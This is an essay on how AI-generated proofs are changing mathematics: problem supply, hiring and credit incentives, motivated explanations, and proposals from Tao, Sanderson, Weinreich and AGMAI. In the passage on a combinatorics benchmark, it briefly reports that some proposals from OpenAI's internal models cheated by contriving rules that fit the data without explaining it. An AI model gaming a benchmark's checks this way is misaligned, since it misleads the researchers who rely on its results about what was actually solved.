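Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that Thurston solved all the major open problems about foliations in four or five years. France had been the world centre of the subject, but the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris, eventually disappeared. Thurston recalled a "dramatic evacuation" in which mathematicians advised one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations.

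In 1994 Thurston wrote that the subject still had many interesting and probably approachable questions, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced much faster if people had stayed in it. In his 1976 paper he had called for further work, especially with the geometrical methods of his predecessors, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture.

He blamed the evacuation mainly on how he had written up his results and what he had left for other people. His papers assumed background that few readers shared and contained cryptic remarks, such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation, so newcomers found the main proofs very hard to learn. He had also supposed that people wanted answers, but he came to believe that they wanted personal understanding even more and needed theorems of their own to get credit. By 1994 he thought few mathematicians understood foliations nearly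 as well as experts had at the field's height.

Thurston acted differently when he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and tried to convey how he thought. He concentrated on definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove, which left other people room to discover some. The subject thrived, but his central conjecture, that every three-dimensional space splits into pieces with one of eight kinds of geometry, remained open until Grigory Perelman proved it in 2002. Thurston had tried hard to prove it himself and said he was "truly gratified".

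These are Thurston's own explanations, and nobody can test them directly. He changed both his exposition and his pace in publishing theorems, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Three-dimensional geometry may also have been a richer subject than foliations. But if he was right about foliations, OpenAI's October release combined both of his mistakes, because its proofs were hard to learn from and it claimed hundreds of results at once. A company can correct the first mistake by explaining its proofs better. Holding theorems back for other people to discover would be harder, since a competitor could announce them first.

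Calegari sees a similar pattern in the classification of finite simple groups. Once the famous problem was solved, mathematicians mostly moved on, though rich questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups, exists at all. Calegari imagines how a group theorist in 1970 would have felt if somebody had scattered smudged copies of the finished classification over the office floor, and suspects that some fields felt like this in October. He wants mathematicians to rewrite those results, as Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to do with the classification, and to treat the subjects as ready for further investigation.

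### Where new problems come from

Solving a problem can also raise a question that nobody could have asked before. *AI discovery in combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving paths on a square grid. Each path runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, goes only up or to the right, and never drops below the diagonal. Its area is the number of whole squares between it and the diagonal. Algebraists had a family of polynomials that seemed to count these paths by area and by some other number that nobody could identify. Mathematicians took eight years to find one that worked, which James Haglund called the bounce.

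A grid of side 3 has five paths, whose (area, bounce) pairs are (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). Swapping the two numbers in every pair gives the same list in reverse. Mathematicians have proved with algebra that this symmetry holds on every grid, but the proof does not give a rule that turns each path into a partner with the numbers swapped. Finding such a rule became an important open problem, which mathematicians could not state until they had defined the bounce.

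AI is already working on that problem too. Cainelli and colleagues made it one of 29 open problems in a benchmark that asks for simple rules to explain such patterns. GPT-6 Astra, with two hours for each problem, produced nothing that passed their checks. OpenAI's internal models then returned proposals for 21 of the problems. The team considers ten of these genuine solutions, while at least four relied on some form of cheating, such as a rule contrived to fit the data without explaining it. One proposal was for the rule that swaps area and bounce, and the team had still to assess it. The benchmark does not require proofs, so even a genuine rule may leave people with a conjecture to prove. (The "bigger problems" in the paper's subtitle are different ones, about the ethics of solving much of a field with AI, and about releasing, digesting and crediting the results.)

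The stock of good problems can be replenished, because people who understand a solution can find new questions in it. But the stock still shrinks if AI systems solve problems faster than people find new ones. Tao's term "non-renewable" is therefore too strong, although his worry about the pace does not depend on it.

In the slides for his October lecture at Caltech, Tao writes that most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. He adds that the frontier will always expand because there is no limit to how hard problems can be. This is reassuring for the subject as a whole, but less so for a student with a few years to finish a thesis. If the nearest unsolved problems become much harder, a beginner has to learn more before reaching any of them.

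Other sciences can supply questions beyond the existing list of famous problems. Auffinger reports that many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics. Knot theory has already helped to explain how enzymes untangle DNA. Buckmaster points to physics, where researchers often rely on arguments that give the right answer without a rigorous justification. Yu Deng, who signed the declaration, needed years of work with Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma to derive the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas, from the motion of colliding particles. Buckmaster hopes that AI will make similar derivations possible for theories where they would be too hard to do by hand.

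A problem can also keep teaching people after it is solved, as the case of cubes did for Gowers. Calegari has wanted since he was 15 to know what number the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, called ζ(3), really is. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that it is not a fraction. Calegari says the proof has inspired him for more than 30 years, much less for its conclusion than for its hints of a deeper theory. He could follow those hints because he had a career in which to do it, and Ranade's students are no longer sure they will have one.

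## What mathematicians could reward instead

Whether Ranade's students can have such careers depends partly on what universities and journals choose to reward. Doğan, in his contribution to Proofs and Prompts, objects that mathematicians themselves created the reward for solutions. The declaration calls problem solving a proxy for understanding but does not say who uses it as one. The main users are hiring committees, editors and prize juries, and all of these groups include mathematicians.

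### The incentives that mathematicians built

Ethan Sussman, a postdoc at Northwestern University, develops the objection in *Only Anatevka* (Sussman, 2026). He quotes an open letter's warning that people working on a result that an AI system also proves "may be forced to abruptly abort" their projects, and he asks who would force them. Buckmaster and Córdoba have tenure, Martínez-Zoroa is on track for it, and no AI company can tell them what to work on. If their approach would still bring insight after OpenAI's proof, their colleagues are free to publish it and give it prizes. Sussman concludes that if they would stop anyway because they can no longer be first, the profession was rewarding the wrong thing, whatever the companies did wrong.

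Changing what mathematicians reward works best for people with secure jobs. A postdoc whose contract ends next summer cannot wait for committees to change their minds, and the companies gave the profession only months to revise habits formed over decades. But mathematicians can change their own criteria without anyone's permission, which they cannot do with OpenAI's choice of problems.

Sussman grants that committees have a good reason to want an objective metric. He describes the one they use, half in jest, as a formula. If a candidate's papers have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂, and so on, the candidate's score is

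(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + …)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the score is the total of the papers' strengths, which he thinks is how theoretical physicists judge one another. When *p* is much larger, as in mathematics, the strongest papers determine nearly the whole score. With *p* = 4, one paper of strength 10 scores 10, ten papers of strength 3 score 5.3, and a hundred of them score only 9.5. This used to protect mathematics from people who published many minor papers, but it offers no protection against a model that can supply the one strong paper. After OpenAI's October release, Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal".

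People who dislike the system still have to compete in it. Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with his supervisor improving the proof until the new ideas stood out. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who rushes forces everyone else to rush. He wants hiring committees to rewrite their job listings in the current cycle and journals to revise their reviewing guidelines, without waiting for the whole discipline to agree on what to value.

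A simple model shows how much early reforms would help. Suppose two equally able candidates compete for the same jobs, and each either rushes out many unexplained results or publishes fewer and explains them well. Unreformed committees prefer the candidate who rushed, reformed committees prefer the one who explained, and both kinds choose at random if the candidates did the same thing. Let *q* be the share of committees that have reformed. If the rival rushes, a candidate wins a share *q* of the jobs by explaining and half by rushing. If the rival explains, those shares become one half and 1 − *q*. In both cases, explaining is the better choice only when *q* is more than one half. The first few departments to reform would therefore do little to change how candidates behave. They would still have a reason to go first, because they would face little competition in hiring the people who explain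 their work well regardless.

### Motivated explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes widely watched videos about mathematics, has the most specific suggestion. In a guest post on Tao's blog, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), he proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to what proving an open problem has earned. He means any work that mainly aims to answer "how would you think of that?", even if only specialists can follow it.

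Kummer's ideal numbers illustrate how such an explanation differs from a proof. A textbook usually defines an ideal at the start, and the reader finds out later what it is for. A motivated explanation would start with Lamé's belief that his numbers break into primes in only one way, show an example where this fails, and introduce ideals only once the reader can see the problem they solve. Every statement in a proof has to be correct, but Sanderson thinks an explanation is often better if it starts from a slightly wrong idea that is easy to imagine having. An explanation should also show why the theorem is the right one to state and how people use it, as well as why it is true. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls one version of this "discovery fiction", a story that goes from a simple wrong idea to a better one, whether or not anybody took that route. Tao's account of the Jacobian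 counterexample comes close to this form, because Fable's map appears only at the end.

Sanderson admits that such work can't be simply valid or invalid, and that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Instead of checking it mechanically, a reader can ask whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. He uses this test on his own videos and finds the answer close enough to yes or no for practical purposes. Referees could apply it to research papers, though they would sometimes disagree, because the origin of an idea may be clear to a topologist but not to an analyst.

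In *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*, Alonso (2026) reports that Sanderson also imagines mathematicians treating open problems of exposition as seriously as other open problems, and hiring committees giving weight to good textbooks. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample left one problem of exposition open.

Such work currently has low status, as Gowers's experience suggests. He spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen fields of research. He has said that he probably would not have been offered the job without a Fields Medal, and that medallists feel freer to do slightly different things. Sanderson considers the book one of the best collections of motivated explanations, and he thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a medal to justify the time. He acknowledges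 that a cynic could call his proposal self-serving, although he earns his living outside academia.

Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician at Saint-Étienne who helps to maintain Lean's mathematical library, sees more understanding in formal proofs than Sanderson's contrast suggests. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people who formalise mathematics understand it better, and that this understanding is the content of the scientific work they produce. This is plausible when a person does the work, because they have to choose definitions and decide how general each statement should be. But Lean does not check whether those choices are good, and now that AI agents can formalise even Fermat's Last Theorem, a formal proof is no longer evidence that a person made those choices.

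A motivated explanation has the same weakness. Discovery fiction does not have to be true, so a model could write a plausible, perhaps excellent, story for any theorem. These stories would help readers, so anyone who cares about understanding has good reason to want many more of them. But a committee that counted them would learn no more about the person who submitted one than it now learns from a proof.

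### Tao's transfer of prestige

In his August essay, Tao asks mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. In a social media post that Weinreich quotes, he wrote that some of the prestige of the first proof should go to "the humans who successfully verify and digest such proofs".

These activities are hard to reward because outsiders see little of them. Most referees are anonymous, so only an editor can tell whether someone's reports are good. If universities counted reports, referees would have a reason to write many short ones or have a model draft them. Getting a theory into textbooks is much harder to fake, because other people have to choose to teach it, but that can take decades, and young mathematicians need jobs before then. Routine checking may also be too dull to carry much prestige,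 as Weinreich expects. The people who simplified the proof of the Komlós conjecture apparently needed no new incentives, but specialists had long wanted that result.

Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk before publication tests the author as well as the paper, with specialists in the audience as judges. An author who didn't understand the material could present AI-generated slides for an hour, but would struggle with unexpected questions. Tao would like to see more new venues such as *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. Such a journal lets a talk count as a publication, though a talk recorded without live questions would be easier to give without understanding the material.

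The rule would also keep some useful truths out of the journals. For example, an unexplained proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis would have completed the French work on the André–Oort conjecture. Mathematicians could avoid most of this problem by releasing a checked proof in a repository immediately and publishing it in a journal when somebody can explain it.

### Judging people instead of papers

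Weinreich would replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who demonstrates the "authoritative understanding" of a work that people now expect from an author could claim co-ownership, even after publication. Some papers would have a few co-owners and others hundreds. Journals would decide what counts as a demonstration and keep the records.

Under co-ownership, a person who comes to understand a theorem later takes no credit away from the person who understood it first. Priority, by contrast, can go to only one group, so a rumour can start a race. Co-ownership would give people less reason to keep ideas secret, and a student could still earn credit for a theorem that a machine had already proved.

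Certifying co-owners this way would take an enormous amount of time. Weinreich notes that explaining an entire paper to a properly sceptical audience often amounts to a graduate course. If a course takes 40 hours and three experts attend, certifying one co-owner of one paper takes 120 hours of their time. He replies that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have the hours to spare, and he thinks it sounds like fun. Journals would be tempted to accept something quicker, such as a short interview, and friends could vouch for one another. If committees then began to count co-ownerships, they would again be judging mathematicians by a list.

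Two of Weinreich's other suggestions are weaker. He wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. Departments have no reliable way to tell whether a paper is AI-free, so the policy would reward people who use AI and hide it.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT want the profession to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that hiring and graduate training rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, with papers no longer decisive on their own. Buckmaster has made a related proposal, which Alonso (2026) summarises in *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»* as giving credit for the quality of exposition, collaboration and the development of new methods, and no longer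 for speed or a journal's prestige.

If 300 people apply for one position and three experts spend two hours examining what each applicant understands, the examinations take 1,800 hours of expert time. A department could manage the 60 hours needed to examine a shortlist of ten, but it would probably use publication lists to choose the shortlist unless it found another way. Most applicants would then be rejected without anyone examining what they understand.

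### Planning for better models

In "A beginning for mathematics", Litt warns against rewarding skills just because AI is currently bad at them. He thinks AI systems arguably still lag behind people at building theories, asking questions and exposition. But models improve much faster than universities change their rules. If a department spent two years rewriting its criteria to favour exposition, models could be better at it than its staff by the time it finished. Litt would plan for models that surpass people at nearly everything, and adjust later if they turn out to have lasting weaknesses.

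Even then, he argues, human understanding would remain worth cultivating, because people do not come to understand a machine's answers just by having them. Universities already teach calculus to students whose lecturers know it better, and nobody considers the lecturers' greater knowledge a reason not to teach it.

Litt wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door to talk about mathematics. He worries that much of the debate, including some of his own earlier writing, has tried to protect institutions such as peer review more than the values they serve. His examples are easy to support but would be hard to measure, because a university that counted seminars would get more of them, but perhaps with fewer people listening.

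Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, argues in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) that the successes of automated theorem provers obscure a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics. He set out that vision in October in *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026). On the narrow view, mathematicians solve problems, and when a problem is too hard they solve an easier version and vary it. AI has disrupted this practice because it can now generate results that a year earlier would have made respectable papers. On the broader view, mathematics is a culture of rigorous reasoning that gives people the language and abstractions to think more reliably, and that culture has survived centuries of change in mathematicians' daily work.

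Avigad advises mathematicians to solve harder problems and to "think bigger thoughts". He based the first piece of advice partly on the observation that AI had so far solved open problems by combining available techniques, though he acknowledged that this might soon change. Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians can no longer assume that a problem is too hard for AI to solve. The second depends less on what models can do, because mathematicians choose their own problems and decide which solutions they like, and they can continue to do so as models improve.

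His example is the lecture on the foundations of geometry that Bernhard Riemann gave in 1854 to qualify as a teacher at Göttingen. It introduced the idea of a curved space of any dimension, decades before Einstein needed one. Avigad credits the mathematician Matthew Ballard with pointing out that no reinforcement-learning setup could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to arrive. A hiring committee that waited for measurable results would have missed them too. But Gauss was in the audience, and according to Richard Dedekind he was deeply impressed. An expert could recognise the importance of the ideas long before anybody could measure it. Few committees include an expert of Gauss's calibre, however, and anyone can announce a grand vision or invent a concept with little effort, as Goedecke did with his useless set of numbers.

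### What institutions had done by December 2026

The new organisations have focused more on AI companies than on academic rewards. On 21 September nine mathematicians, among them Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed a group to advise AI companies on how they deal with mathematics. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. The group has no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members are unpaid, nobody else takes part in their conversations, and they have signed nothing that limits their public statements apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

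The group consulted mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), came out on 29 September and open by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If a company has a result anyway, and a mathematician there fully understands it, that person should submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should still release it as soon as possible, but should also:

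- search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible;
- state how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

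The company should then help pay for people to understand the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding how to spend the money. These rules give the company an incentive that the profession's own system lacks, because releasing an unexplained proof would cost it money. But the payment is voluntary, since the group cannot require it.

OpenAI's October release, a week later, followed these recommendations only in part. The company disclosed how often its model had failed, but most of the problems came without a complete Lean proof, and nearly all without a summary of the model's thinking. It also ignored the request to stop. In a statement the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association grew out of about 150 emails that Weinreich received after he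 circulated his essay. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Of these, 654 used no AI in their research, so about a third opposed the companies' conduct but had not given up the technology.

The journal and conference policies that Harlev cites come from machine learning. The conference NeurIPS has acted against AI-generated papers in one of its tracks. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has put more weight on clear writing in accepting papers, and it limits how many an author can submit in a year. The conference ICLR also has a quota. Quotas make authors choose their best work, but a prolific group can get around them by spreading its papers among more names. Harlev considers these measures too limited, since monthly submissions to the main preprint server have almost doubled since 2025 in the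 mathematical fields that AI has affected most. The IMU does not award the next Fields Medals until 2030, so its committee has some time to decide what they should recognise.

### Whether a new measure would fail too

A text will probably stop being good evidence of its author's understanding once models can write that kind of text well. Counting such texts makes this worse, because models can also produce more of them. A live examination is more robust, because a candidate who rehearsed with a model for weeks until they could answer two hours of questions from specialists would have learned the material. Goodhart's law does much less damage when the easiest way to score well is to achieve the goal. This advantage would shrink if the candidate took the examination online with a model listening in.

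Judging people in person brings back problems that written proofs had reduced. A fluent speaker can seem to understand more than a shy one, and a well-connected student gets more invitations to speak. If five judges make independent errors of similar size, averaging their opinions reduces the typical error by more than half, but it doesn't correct a prejudice they share. Sussman mentions G. H. Hardy's view that exposition is work for "second-rate minds". A panel that agreed with Hardy would mark down the work that Sanderson and Tao want to promote.

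If mathematicians relied only on personal judgement, they would no longer discover people through written work alone, as Hardy discovered Ramanujan. In 1913 Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent Hardy a letter full of strange formulas, and Hardy concluded from them that the writer must be a mathematician of the highest class. A similar letter today would be little evidence of its writer's ability, since a model could have produced the formulas. Hardy would have to talk to the writer before judging him, and an unknown clerk would need some other way to get that conversation.
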